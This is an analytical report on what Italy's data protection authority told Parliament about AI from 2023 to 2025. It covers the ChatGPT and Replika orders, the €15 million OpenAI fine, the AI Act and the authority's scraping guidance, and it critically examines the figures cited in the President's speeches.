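# What Italy's data protection authority told Parliament about AI in its annual reports, 2023–2025

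## The annual report and the first speech after the ChatGPT order, July 2023

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, usually called Garante Privacy or just the Garante, is Italy's independent data protection authority. Parliament elects its four board members, who choose a President from among themselves. In 2020 they chose Pasquale Stanzione, a professor of private law. Most of the Garante's work concerns matters such as unwanted sales calls, leaked hospital records and employers who read their staff's email, and has little to do with artificial intelligence. But in the spring of 2023 it ordered OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. According to ThePrint, this made Italy the first western European country to curb the chatbot. The Garante has told Parliament about AI every summer since.

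Article 154 of the Italian privacy code obliges the Garante to report to Parliament on each year's work. This results in three texts: a full report, a speech and a press summary. The Italian word *relazione* can mean either the report or the speech. The full report is a work of reference. Garante Privacy's *Relazione annuale 2022* (2023), which reached the Senate on 24 July 2023, has 25 chapters and a statistical part. The President presents the report to politicians and officials in a speech, which was thirty pages long in 2023, and he chooses its themes and argues for them. The Garante's media office issues the press summary, a short digest with the main figures, on the same day. The summary for the following year is Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull'attività 2023* (2024).

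The report and the speech also cover different periods. The report on 2022 covers decisions from that calendar year, and its four-page chapter on AI reflects the period before ChatGPT. Apart from an order against the facial recognition company Clearview AI, its cases mostly concern public bodies. The Bank of Italy wanted to use AI to help handle customer complaints, and the tax agency wanted to use machine learning on bank account records to find likely evaders. The Garante told the agency to record how far humans took part in each decision and to leave officials free to overrule the machine. It described its decisions on AI as still limited in scope. In his speech on 6 July 2023, Stanzione also discussed what had happened since the end of 2022.

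### Powers and figures

Most of the Garante's powers come from the GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. It covers nearly anything an organisation does with information about an identifiable person, including copying it from websites to train a model. The organisation needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent, a contract, or a "legitimate interest" of its own that the person's rights do not outweigh. It must also tell people what it does with their data and keep the data accurate. The Garante can demand information from a company, warn it that planned processing is likely to break the law, order it to change its practices, limit or forbid processing, and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also impose a provisional limitation, which stops the processing while an inquiry continues. In very urgent cases the President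 can order one alone, but the order lapses unless the board ratifies it at its next meeting, within thirty days.

The AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems, was still a proposal in July 2023. Unlike the GDPR, it applies whether or not a system handles personal data, and its rules depend on how the system is used. It bans a few uses, requires safeguards such as documentation and human oversight for "high-risk" ones, and places few requirements on the rest. Nobody had yet decided which Italian authority would enforce it, and the Garante had an interest in that decision. At a hearing in the Chamber of Deputies in March 2022, according to Garante Privacy, Stanzione had argued that the remit of data protection authorities should extend to AI systems that process personal data.

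Stanzione gave only one total in the speech for the Garante's use of its powers: 317 cases in 2022 in which it had applied corrective or sanctioning measures. A Brazilian account of the presentation, IHU's *A tecnologia deve ser para a pessoa ou se corre o risco*, has the other headline figures, including 442 decisions by the board, 9,218 replies to complaints and reports, and €9.5 million in fines collected. The €9.5 million is the money received in 2022, whichever year the fines date from, so it is not the total value of the 317 measures. Many such measures also involve no fine. Of the 388 that the Garante took in 2021, only 172 were fines, according to Deloitte Legal's *La relazione annuale del Garante Privacy* (2022). Fondazione Mondo Digitale's *A Little Privacy* wrongly combines the 317 and the €9.5 million as "317 fines and corrective measures for a total of 9.5 million fines".

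The Garante may collect far less in fines than it imposes, because a company can appeal, refuse to pay, or settle for half the amount if it accepts the decision in time. In February 2022 it fined Clearview AI €20 million, more than twice the €9.5 million it collected in total that year. *C'è sempre meno rispetto per la nostra privacy* (Razzante, 2022) puts the amount collected in 2021 at about €13.5 million. The drop in collections from 2021 to 2022 is therefore weak evidence that the Garante had become more lenient. The fall in measures from 388 to 317 is somewhat better evidence of a quieter year, but inspections rose from 49 to 140 because the pandemic no longer kept inspectors at home. None of these figures includes the orders against AI chatbots that made the Garante famous, since those came in 2023.

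### The orders against Replika and ChatGPT

The first of them concerned Replika, a "virtual friend" chatbot from the American company Luka that users can set up as a friend, a romantic partner or a mentor. Journalists had tested it and reported that it gave children wholly unsuitable answers. Stanzione set out the Garante's own findings in the order that followed, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023). Users gave a name, an email address and a gender to open an account, but no age, and they could keep using the chatbot even after telling it they were minors. Luka's terms barred children under 13 and required a parent's permission up to 18. Luka also advertised Replika as a way to improve one's mood and calm anxiety, which the Garante counted against it, reasoning that a product that affects the emotions is riskier for fragile people.

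Much of the Garante's legal reasoning about Luka came up again in the ChatGPT case. Luka's privacy policy did not explain the essentials of what it did with data, especially children's, so nobody could tell which legal basis it relied on. For children, that basis could not be a contract, since minors cannot enter into a contract for such a service under Italian law. The Garante therefore imposed a provisional limitation covering all users in Italy, because Luka had no way to tell adults from children. On 22 June, two weeks before the speech, it told Luka in a further decision to improve its privacy policy and age checks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority ruled on investigation into Replika*. It fined Luka €5 million in 2025.

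On 20 March 2023, a software bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations, and it may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. The bug brought ChatGPT to the Garante's attention, and the Garante opened an inquiry on its own initiative. On 30 March, Stanzione signed an urgent provisional limitation on OpenAI's data processing. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the four grounds: OpenAI gave no proper notice to the people whose data it collected; it had no valid legal basis for using personal data to train its models; ChatGPT produced false statements about people, in breach of the GDPR's accuracy requirement; and nothing kept out children under 13, although OpenAI's terms barred them.

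The Garante forbade the processing of data about people in Italy, and OpenAI itself then cut off Italian users. Newspapers called this a ban, which was close to the practical effect, since a chatbot cannot run if it may not process what its users type. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government and said he expected OpenAI to comply with all privacy laws.

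OpenAI wrote on 3 April that it was willing to meet the Garante, and its managers spoke to the Garante's board by video on 5 April. The board ratified Stanzione's order on 8 April. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then offered to suspend the limitation if OpenAI met seven demands by the end of April, and added two more with later deadlines. The table lists these demands alongside OpenAI's responses, which Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) later recorded.

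| What the Garante demanded | Deadline | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| A public notice explaining training, for users and non-users alike | 30 April | Published a privacy policy on training and a help page |
| A tool to object to the use of data obtained from third parties | 30 April | Offered an online form and an email address |
| A tool to correct false personal data, or erase them where correction is technically impossible | 30 April | Offered the same form and address; said it was still researching correction |
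| A link to the notice before sign-up, and on existing users' first return | 30 April | Added links and a pop-up window |
| Consent or legitimate interest, not contract, as the basis for training on users' data | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
| A way for users to keep their own data out of training | 30 April | Offered an opt-out form |
| An age gate to exclude minors, going by the age they state | 30 April | Refused under-13s; let in 13- to 17-year-olds who confirmed a parent's consent |
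| A plan for real age verification | 31 May, to start by 30 September | Listed five possible methods on 31 May; chose a provider on 29 September |
| An information campaign in the mass media, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Ran an interview and newspaper notices without prior agreement |

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after four weeks. In a statement that day, quoted in ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023), the Garante stressed that OpenAI had also extended some of the new information to people outside Europe. According to The Fix's *Why ChatGPT is back in Italy and what its return tells us*, Italian users saw a window headed "Welcome back, Italy" and only had to click a green button to confirm that they were 18, or at least 13 with a parent's consent. But ThePrint reported that users who wanted to object to training had to fill in a form with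 detailed personal information, including prompts that showed ChatGPT using their data.

The demands on behalf of non-users raised the central question of whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training on their data. In May OpenAI told the Garante that it trained its models on material that it or others had collected from the open internet, material it had licensed, and material supplied by users and its own trainers. It said it skipped sites with large amounts of personal data, but the internet material may still include data about anyone who has ever appeared on a web page. People who have never used ChatGPT have no contract with OpenAI and have not consented to this use of their data. That left legitimate interest as the only legal basis that could plausibly cover web scraping, the automated mass collection of material from websites. The Garante let OpenAI rely on it for the time being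 and left open whether it was lawful.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, discussed the Garante's position and set up a task force on ChatGPT (Privacy Laws & Business, *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*). The Garante also continued its own inquiry, which ended in a €15 million fine. An Italian court overturned the fine in March 2026 (Newman, 2026, *OpenAI sees Italian court overturn €15m GDPR decision*).

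### The speech of 6 July 2023

Stanzione (2023) returned to ChatGPT twice in *Il potere dell'innovazione e la solitudine digitale* ("The power of innovation and digital solitude"). He first said the Garante's intervention had made it possible to steer the development of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) in a direction compatible with the protection of the person. Later he added that the case proved dialogue with the Garante could direct innovation instead of "blocking" it, and he took credit for prompting the European task force. He put "blocking" in inverted commas in answer to three months of criticism.

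Some of that criticism was about procedure. In a message of 2 April that Benedetto (2023) quoted on an Italian mailing list, the lawyer Carlo Blengino pointed out that Stanzione had signed the order alone, as a matter too urgent to wait for the board, without explaining the urgency. Blengino thought this was not a good start and invited polemics. His criticism seems fair, since ChatGPT had been available since November 2022 and all four of the faults that the Garante listed had been there from the beginning. The only new event was the bug of 20 March, which was not among the four grounds. The board ratified the order nine days after it was issued, which dealt with the lone signature but hardly with the missing explanation. The order also had defenders. Razzante (2023), in *Intelligenza artificiale, dal Garante un altolà opportuno*, welcomed it the day after it was issued as a timely halt,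 and noted that no other authority in the world had taken such a decision.

For four weeks the Garante did block ChatGPT in Italy, or at least caused OpenAI to block it. After that, there is a fair case for Stanzione's view that the Garante was steering the technology. OpenAI explained its training in public, gave up contract as a legal basis and let people opt out, and it probably would not have done all this by the end of April without the order. But "steering the development" of generative AI is too strong. Nearly everything OpenAI changed was a notice, a form or a log-in page, and the Garante did not require it to retrain a model. Only one of the order's grounds, false statements about real people, concerned how the technology behaves, and on that OpenAI could only promise further research.

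The dialogue with OpenAI also had problems that Stanzione did not mention in his speech. On 18 May the Garante had written to OpenAI strongly opposing its information campaign, which the company had launched without consulting the Garante. On 22 June, two weeks before the speech, it wrote again to say that the newspaper and television plans fell below expectations and that OpenAI could not use the Garante's logo. Age verification was also unresolved.

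He praised the AI Act for regulating the uses of a technology rather than the technology itself, which gives it some chance of outlasting any particular product. He contrasted this with an American model that leaves rights to the market and a Chinese one that leaves them to the state. His examples of what goes wrong without such rules were mostly about governments. One was SyRI, a Dutch anti-fraud system that he thought showed how software meant to help distribute benefits can deepen inequality. Another was the scoring of citizens for "virtuous" behaviour, which some Italian local authorities had tried and the Garante had examined. At points he spoke as though the Act were already in force, with bans on predictive policing, emotion recognition and facial recognition in public places. Those bans were in the version that the European Parliament had backed in June, but governments had not yet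 agreed to them.

In *Garante privacy ovvero la tragedia della solitudine digitale*, Vita liked the speech but found this part hasty, and objected that a slogan about a third way between the United States and China would not settle the matter. Neither Vita nor Stanzione mentioned that a law that sorts AI by use fits a benefits-scoring system well but is hard to apply to ChatGPT, which has no single use. Stanzione discussed ChatGPT purely as a data protection case and did not try to place it on the Act's scale of risk.

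The phrase "digital solitude" in the title has several meanings in the speech. It mainly describes people who are alone and almost defenceless before a technical power they can neither understand nor challenge. Stanzione also used it for people whom algorithms feed only what they already like, until they cannot bear disagreement, and for bystanders who film violence they might have stopped. He cited a twelve-year-old in Naples whose attackers recorded the beating, and a man whom passers-by filmed as he was killed in Civitanova Marche. Two crimes do not show that life online causes indifference, and Stanzione raised that link only conditionally. The phrase works better as a description of unequal power, which is also the part of the problem that data protection law can address.

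Stanzione said that Replika could have a significant psychological effect on people whose personalities are still forming, and that without safeguards both Replika and ChatGPT would have exposed minors to real risks. He cited 4,618 cases of online child abuse handled by a national police centre, including 430 of grooming, 264 of them with victims under 13, but none of these figures measures harm from AI. He wanted age verification for both chatbots and social networks, carried out by trusted third parties so that platforms would not build up files on children. He also pointed to a working group that the Garante had set up with Agcom, the communications regulator, to promote a code of conduct.

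The section on AI, titled "The man of glass", is the most speculative. Researchers had recently combined brain scans with language models like those behind ChatGPT to reconstruct the meaning of what a person was thinking, and the American regulator had cleared a company to test a brain implant in patients. Stanzione thought the medical promise justified the work. But he asked for a set of "neurorights", starting with "mental privacy", because people lose the freedom to make up their own minds when others can read their thoughts. He feared that technology would become more opaque while people became more transparent, which he associated with undemocratic states.

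The metaverse, the immersive virtual world that technology companies were then promoting, got at least as much attention as ChatGPT. Razzante (2023), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, identified AI and the metaverse as the speech's two main targets. Stanzione expected the metaverse to gather data on users' emotional states and warned that young people might come to depend on an almost dreamlike place and lose touch with reality. He thought the GDPR would cover most of this because its rules do not depend on any particular technology.

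Neither law offered the same reassurance about AI in war. Stanzione had opened his speech with the subject, sixteen months after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, citing self-flying jets, kamikaze drones and the prospect of leaving "tragic choices" to an algorithm. He doubted that even the American military's code of ethics for AI, which promised human supervision, could contain the risks. The Garante had no authority over military AI, and the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act had already excluded systems built only for military purposes.

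## The report on 2023 and the speech of July 2024

By the time Stanzione next addressed Parliament, on 3 July 2024, the European Parliament had approved the AI Act in March and the member states had approved it in May. It entered into force on 1 August. The first three of the seven sections in *Regolare il futuro* ("Regulating the future") covered AI, and the other four covered the courts, health, online hatred and the rest of the Garante's work (Stanzione, 2024). The metaverse had received as much attention as ChatGPT the year before, but now Stanzione gave only one example of it, a penal colony in Sardinia where inmates could use it to see a doctor.

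The speech exists in two versions. The shorter one is apparently what he read out. The longer one has several passages on AI that the shorter one lacks. It opens the volume that the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (2024) sent to the Chamber of Deputies on 26 July together with the full report.

### The year AI spread

Stanzione called 2023 the year in which AI came into mass use, and supported this with statistics of uneven quality, nearly all without a source. The most striking was that AI could replace 85 million jobs in the coming years and create 97 million. The World Economic Forum published those figures in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT, as a forecast for 2025 about machines in general. The 2023 edition of its report instead forecast a net loss by 2027, with 69 million jobs created and 83 million lost from all causes. Stanzione added that AI might deepen inequality,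 a concern he took from the International Monetary Fund and one that does not depend on either forecast.

He also said that one Italian firm in four had already built AI into its production. Istat, the national statistics office, found in 2023 that only 5% of firms with at least ten employees used AI. About a quarter of firms with 250 employees or more used it, so he may have applied a figure for large companies to all Italian firms, most of which are small.

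His figure for medicine is sounder but incomplete. He cited recent research in which 80–90% of drug molecules discovered with AI passed the first phase of clinical trials, which mainly tests safety. In the same research, about 40% succeeded in the second phase, which tests whether a drug works. That is roughly the usual rate, and the sample was small. His figures for young people are vaguer. About 65% supposedly used AI for homework, and two students in three had reportedly prepared for their school-leaving exam with ChatGPT. He said ChatGPT had apparently failed to translate a Greek dialogue attributed to Plato.

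AI use was growing fast, and Stanzione's argument depended only on that. But the Garante had not measured any of these numbers, so they are not its findings.

He then presented the AI Act as Europe's answer. He said Europe had come first in time but above all in values, because the Act and the GDPR together put the human being at the centre of technology. He again contrasted Europe with the United States and with authoritarian states, this time referring to "Sino-Korean" authoritarianism without saying which Korea he meant. In the longer version, he cited President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as an example of American deregulation or piecemeal rules. The example is odd, because the order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

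### The "Oppenheimer moment"

Stanzione's examples of AI in war were drones and self-flying jets in 2023, but in 2024 he turned to software that selects people to kill. He said Israel's Lavender system identified targets in Gaza with a wide tolerance for civilian casualties, and sources quoted by The Guardian blamed the high number of civilian deaths on indiscriminate use of AI. Those sources were Israeli intelligence officers, some of whom described spending about twenty seconds on each target before approving it. Stanzione did not mention that the Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

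He was interested in the role of the human. He said that Lavender still involved a final human decision, but a "merely extrinsic" one, and that armies were testing weapons that could do without it. He thought it reasonable to see autonomous weapons as the new atomic bomb, because of their devastating effects and the lack of rules on their use. This was why he spoke of an "Oppenheimer moment", an expression that Austria's foreign minister had used at a conference on such weapons in Vienna that April. The comparison is right about the lack of rules but misleading about control. Inspectors can look for the rare materials and large installations that a nuclear weapon requires, but an autonomous drone needs cheap parts and software that anyone can copy.

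AI also feeds what Stanzione called "cognitive warfare", the manipulation and monopolisation of information, which some regard as a new cold war. He gave no example of an AI-driven campaign or its effect. He warned about the reaction to such threats. In nervous times citizens ask for more security, he said, and politicians should examine that demand carefully before using AI to meet it.

The two legal texts Stanzione had praised at the start do not cover his gravest example. The final AI Act still excludes military systems, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which he welcomed as the first binding international treaty on the subject, leaves out national defence. He did not mention either exclusion.

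He concluded more broadly that politics must set a limit that technology may not cross, whatever it becomes able to do. He called this limit the "pillars of Hercules" and placed it between two errors, the belief that technology solves everything and the wish to smash the machines. His only concrete example was the brain devices from his 2023 speech, which he again welcomed for patients but not for reading thoughts. He left others to decide where the limit falls for everything else, so it is hard to tell which existing uses of AI he would have stopped.

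### What data protection law can reach

In the legal part of the speech, Stanzione argued that the Garante had been able to act on ChatGPT, Replika and Sora because data protection law governs the core of AI, which is the use of personal data to train algorithms and make automated decisions. He said the law would continue to do so after the AI Act. In the longer version, he said the law already required that people be able to know when an algorithm is being used and what logic it follows, that the algorithm not discriminate, and that the data behind it be accurate and representative.

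The part of this argument about training is strong, as the ChatGPT case had shown. The part about decisions matters less for chatbots, because an answer from ChatGPT is not usually a decision about anyone. The GDPR restricts decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as refusing a loan. This rule may not apply if an official approves whatever the machine proposes, a problem Stanzione had raised about Lavender. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this gap in December 2023, when it held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

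So "the core of AI" is a fair description of what the Garante can regulate, but much lies outside its remit. A model that helps someone write malicious software, or mass-produces false news that isn't about specific people, may cause harm that has little to do with personal data.

The Garante acted on Sora before its launch, though only by requesting information. OpenAI announced Sora, which generates short videos from written descriptions, in February 2024. On 8 March, while the public still had no access to it, the Garante gave the company twenty days to answer a set of questions. It asked what data OpenAI had used for training, where they came from, and whether they included sensitive information, for instance about health, religion or political opinions. If OpenAI meant to offer Sora in the EU, it also had to explain how it would inform people and on what legal basis it would use their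 data. The Garante had gone further with ChatGPT and Replika, issuing orders against both, but it had not started on ChatGPT until four months after its launch.

Stanzione exaggerated when he said that the law's special protections for children had been decisive in controlling under-14s' access to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Replika. Italians can consent to online services for themselves from the age of 14, but ChatGPT's age gate stopped only under-13s who gave their true age.

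Later in the speech, he said that deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings of real people, make it seem that anyone can be imitated and so lead others to undervalue what is unique in a person. To counter violence and hatred online, he recommended digital education, "much more than bans".

### Scraped data, from chatbots to tax

The ChatGPT case had left open whether a company may lawfully collect other people's data from the internet to train a model. According to the full report, the Garante returned to web scraping in December 2023, this time with a fact-finding inquiry into what the operators of public and private websites did, or could do, to protect personal data on their pages from developers of generative AI.

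The guidance that followed in May 2024 is therefore advice to those operators. The Garante suggested that they keep personal data in areas that open only after registration, and that they forbid scraping in their terms of service so that they can sue for breach of contract. It also suggested that they watch for abnormal traffic and limit the number of requests. To obstruct bots, the programs that do the collecting, operators can make visitors pass a test that is hard for software, change the code of their pages regularly, or put details such as phone numbers inside images. They can also name unwanted bots in robots.txt, a file with instructions for automated visitors.

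These measures are optional, and operators may weigh the cost. None of them stops a determined scraper. A bot can ignore robots.txt, and they don't affect pages that companies have already copied. Requiring visitors to register also means the site collects more personal data about them.

The guidance did not settle whether companies can rely on "legitimate interest" to justify scraping. The Garante put off that decision until it had finished its inquiries, including the one into OpenAI. Stanzione nonetheless said in the longer version that the guidance contained essential guarantees to stop our lives from becoming food for algorithms. That claim is hard to accept, because the guidance leaves the work to the school or town council that runs a website and gives the people named on its pages no new way to object.

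Stanzione was firmer about scraping by the state. Under a tax reform, the revenue agency was to offer small businesses and the self-employed a two-year agreement to pay tax on an income estimated in advance. In its opinion on the draft decree, the Garante asked the government to delete a reference that could have allowed the agency to use scraped data to assess the risk of evasion. Stanzione argued that such data is largely inaccurate and could badly distort the picture of what a taxpayer can afford. He said accuracy would also help the agency, since bad data would lead it to pursue the wrong people.

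This is one of the better arguments in the speech, although he overstated it by saying that errors in training data multiply "in geometric proportion". Random errors in a large data set can partly cancel out. Systematic errors are more dangerous, as is a single false match between a taxpayer and a stranger's holiday photographs. The Garante had accepted machine learning on bank records, with human checks, in 2022, so it was not against algorithms in tax enforcement as such. Bank records are far more intrusive than a public web page, but they are much more likely to be correct and to belong to the right person.

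### Who should enforce the AI Act

The AI Act left each country to choose the authorities that would enforce it, and Stanzione wanted Italy to choose the Garante. He argued that the Act already gave data protection authorities a special role in areas where AI can worsen an unequal relationship, which he listed in the longer version as immigration, law enforcement, justice and democratic processes. He also argued that AI's effects on fundamental rights call for an authority that does not answer to the government. For this he drew on the philosopher Norberto Bobbio, who saw rights of liberty as a "frontier territory" where majority rule reaches its limits.

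The government had already chosen two other agencies to supervise AI, both of which report to the prime minister's office. Under the AI bill that the cabinet approved in April 2024, the Agency for Digital Italy would accredit the bodies that check AI systems, and the National Cybersecurity Agency would inspect systems and impose penalties. Judging by the bill, the government chose them because they already existed and because it wanted the supervisors to promote AI as well, the first by encouraging innovation and the second in cybersecurity. The Garante would keep its powers over personal data.

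There is a case for the government's choice. Much of the AI Act is product safety law, and a faulty AI component in a machine or a lift may involve no personal data. The Garante also called its own staff and funds insufficient in the report on 2023, and Stanzione asked for more staff in the speech.

Stanzione's argument about independence is much stronger where the state itself uses AI. If the police want to scan faces in a crowd, an agency under the prime minister would be checking on another part of the same government. The Act addresses this problem, but it favours data protection authorities less than he implied. For the sensitive areas he listed, a country may choose either its data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence.

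In July 2024 the European Data Protection Board also recommended that countries appoint their data protection authorities for these areas. In November the European Commission, commenting on the Italian bill, reminded the government that the Act requires the authorities in these areas to be independent. The bill was still before the Senate at the end of the year, and Parliament kept the two agencies when it passed the law in 2025.

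### AI in the full report

The full report is in places more accurate than the speech. In it, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali explained how much narrower the Act's final bans were than those Stanzione had described in July 2023. Police may not predict crime solely from a person's profile or characteristics, but they may use other methods. The ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and schools. Police may still use real-time remote scanning to identify people under certain conditions, normally with prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority, and they must notify the data protection authority.

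The Garante also pointed out that the final Act has rules for general-purpose AI, which the Commission's first proposal had not mentioned. Developers must meet transparency requirements, and those with the most powerful models must also test them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. These rules partly address the problem that ChatGPT has no single use by which to classify it. Stanzione did not mention them in his speech, although they were the part of the Act most relevant to the companies he had been dealing with.

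The most practical new text on AI was a set of ten principles for national health services, which the Garante adopted in September 2023 and published on 10 October. The fourth principle includes three rules that come from the GDPR and recent case law of Italy's highest administrative court. Patients must be able to know that an automated process exists and to understand its logic. A human must be able to check, confirm or reject its result. The operators of the process must prevent discrimination, including by correcting errors in the data.

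The other principles cover what a health authority must do before it starts. If it relies on the public interest as its legal basis, it needs a national law that expressly allows the system. It must assess the risks, because the system would process vulnerable people's health data on a large scale. It must also settle who is responsible for each use of the data, and document how it trained and tested the model, what biases it looked for and how it corrected them. The Garante wanted "highly qualified" human supervision, which is more useful than supervision alone because a doctor who cannot judge the output can only approve it. It sent the principles to national and local health authorities and opened an inquiry into a regional pilot project that used AI to help diagnose rare diseases.

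The Garante also applied similar reasoning to smaller cases. It said that machine learning in several projects of the national statistics programme needed qualified human supervision. When a member of parliament asked about software that measures how much remote employees work, it pointed to the long-standing limits on surveillance by employers. It also noted that a recent decree had narrowed employers' duty to inform staff about automated systems, so that the duty covered only fully automated ones.

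The report covers the orders on ChatGPT and Replika in barely a page, in a chapter on electronic communications that names neither product. In the press summary, Garante Privacy mentioned only that it had stopped Replika. The report adds that in June 2023 it agreed to lift the limitation, subject to conditions. One was a waiting period, so that a child refused by the age gate could not immediately try again with an earlier date of birth.

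### The figures for 2023

The Garante took 394 corrective and sanctioning measures in 2023, about a quarter more than the 317 in 2022. That figure appears in the press summary and the full report's main table, but a more detailed table in the report adds up to 396. The 396 measures included 166 fines, 65 reprimands and 62 limitations or bans on processing. The rest included eight warnings but were mostly orders to change a practice, satisfy someone's request, or correct or delete data. The limitations and bans presumably include the orders against ChatGPT and Replika.

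Fines collected fell from €9.5 million to €7,977,343, even though the number of measures rose. Offenders paid about €6.4 million of this voluntarily, and the state recovered the other €1.5 million through enforcement. As in 2022, a single fine was larger than the total collected that year. In September 2023 the Garante fined an energy supplier €10 million over contracts that customers had never asked for.

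Inspections rose only from 140 to 144. The Garante's own staff carried out 51 of them and the Guardia di Finanza, Italy's financial police, carried out the other 93. Another 49 checks, on websites' use of cookies, took place online. Organisations reported 2,037 data breaches, 63% in the private sector and 37% in the public sector. Ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, was among the most frequent causes. The number of breaches depends partly on how many organisations noticed them and reported them.

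Garante Privacy stated in the press summary that it had answered 19,281 complaints and reports, which is plainly wrong. The full report gives 9,281 in several places, close to the 2022 figure of 9,218.

AI hardly appears in these statistics. The Garante received 120,311 complaints and reports in 2023, of which 113,829 went to the department for online networks and marketing and one went to the department for artificial intelligence. There may have been more complaints about AI, since one about a chatbot could easily have gone to the networks department. But the figures suggest that AI, to which Stanzione gave nearly half his sections, was still a very small part of what people brought to the Garante.

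## The report on 2024 and the speech of July 2025

The Garante ended its inquiry into ChatGPT, which began with the bug of March 2023, by fining OpenAI €15 million on 2 November 2024. The fine was its most important decision on generative AI in 2024, the year covered by the report that Stanzione presented to Parliament on 15 July 2025. OpenAI's appeal was still pending when he spoke and succeeded in March 2026.

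### The decision on OpenAI

The Garante announced the decision on 20 December 2024. It found five violations. OpenAI had not notified the Garante of the bug, which the Garante learned of from the press. The GDPR gives companies 72 hours to report a leak that may put people at risk. OpenAI had also used personal data to train its models before settling on a legal basis, and had not properly explained this use. It had no way to check users' ages, which exposed children under 13 to unsuitable answers. And it had not run the information campaign on the terms that the Garante set in April 2023. The Garante did not punish OpenAI for false statements about real people, which had been a ground for the original order.

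The Garante reasoned that a company has to choose its legal basis for training before it starts using the data, and has to be able to prove that it did. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The impact assessment it later sent to the Garante was dated 19 May 2023, according to Garante Privacy, and the first draft was dated 24 February 2023. OpenAI argued that it had a legitimate interest in training and had taken steps to protect people. It said it took nothing from the dark web, used software to remove personal information when fine-tuning its models, and told the outside workers who categorised data to leave personal details out.

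The Garante did not decide whether that interest was strong enough, so the fine left open the central question of 2023, whether a company may train a model on data about people who have never dealt with it. The European Data Protection Board partly answered that question in an opinion of 17 December 2024. It accepted that a developer can rely on legitimate interest if three tests are met. The interest must be lawful, real and clearly stated. The developer must need the personal data and have no less intrusive way to reach the same end. Finally, people's rights must not outweigh the interest, a balance that depends partly on whether they could reasonably expect this use of their data. Filters and opt-outs count in the developer's favour. The Board left national authorities to apply the tests to particular models.

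Besides the fine, the Garante ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online, with content agreed in advance. It had never before used its power to order such a campaign. OpenAI was to explain to users and non-users how it collects data for training and how they can object. This might have helped non-users more than the fine, since few would object to data collection they had never heard of.

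In February 2024, during the inquiry, OpenAI had established its European headquarters in Ireland. Under the GDPR, a company with a main office in the EU answers chiefly to the authority of the country where that office is. The Garante therefore sent the file to the Irish Data Protection Commission to examine any violations that had continued after the move. This left Ireland with the questions that mattered most for the future, because OpenAI was still training models and ChatGPT could still make false statements about people.

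OpenAI called the decision disproportionate and said it would appeal. It said the fine was nearly twenty times its revenue in Italy in the period concerned. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the GDPR ties the maximum fine to worldwide turnover, and because most people used ChatGPT for free, which makes revenue a poor measure of how many people's data OpenAI held. OpenAI also said the Garante had recognised its approach to privacy as industry-leading, but this is hard to reconcile with the letters of May and June 2023 in which the Garante criticised OpenAI's campaign plans.

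### Newspaper archives and other sources of data

In the introduction to its full report, *Relazione annuale 2024* (2025), the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali described 2024 as a year of looking for ways to reconcile AI's need for information with people's rights. For generative AI, this mostly meant trying to close off sources of data. In May the Garante published guidance on how website operators can obstruct scraping. In November it addressed data that a developer obtains by agreement.

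GEDI, which publishes the newspapers *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, had announced a deal to supply its articles to OpenAI. On 27 November the Garante formally warned GEDI that the deal could break the GDPR. The full report, which names neither company, lists the rules at stake, which restrict the use of sensitive information and criminal records, require companies to tell people how their data is used, and give people rights over it. A newspaper archive contains decades of stories about people's illnesses, politics and trials. The law gives journalists some freedom to publish such stories, but that freedom does not obviously allow a publisher to pass them to a software company for another purpose. GEDI replied that the project had not started and that it had given OpenAI no content.

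The warning is consistent with the advice on scraping, since a person named in an old crime report is no better off if OpenAI pays for the article than if the company copies it without asking. But if websites should keep scrapers out and publishers may not license their archives, it is hard to see where a developer can lawfully get Italian text about real events. In the report, the Garante did not specify any conditions under which a publisher could license an archive.

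The Garante was more constructive in research and health. It examined synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones, as an alternative to personal data. It also took a favourable view of a project whose researchers wanted to include data about dead people when developing a predictive algorithm, because leaving them out could have biased the results. In return, it wanted the researchers to be open about their statistical models and to publish their impact assessment.

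The Garante also talked with the health ministry and the national agency for regional health services about an AI platform to support primary care. It asked for safeguards in a government employment system that uses AI to match people with jobs and to calculate an "affinity index" between them.

### The delivery riders' algorithm

The most detailed AI case in these parts of the report concerned food delivery. On 13 November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo, €5 million, having already fined it in 2021. The Garante opened the new inquiry in 2022, after newspapers reported that the company had disconnected the account of a rider who had died in a road accident during a delivery. About 36,000 riders were active on the platform at the end of that year.

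The platform gave each rider a score based on four factors, and riders with high scores could book shifts first. The shifts with the most work and pay filled up, so riders with low scores could not get them. Within a shift, an algorithm used five other factors to assign orders. In at least some cases the platform also blocked or disconnected riders automatically. The Garante found no significant human involvement in these decisions. Because the decisions could also greatly increase or reduce a rider's chances of work, they came under the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions.

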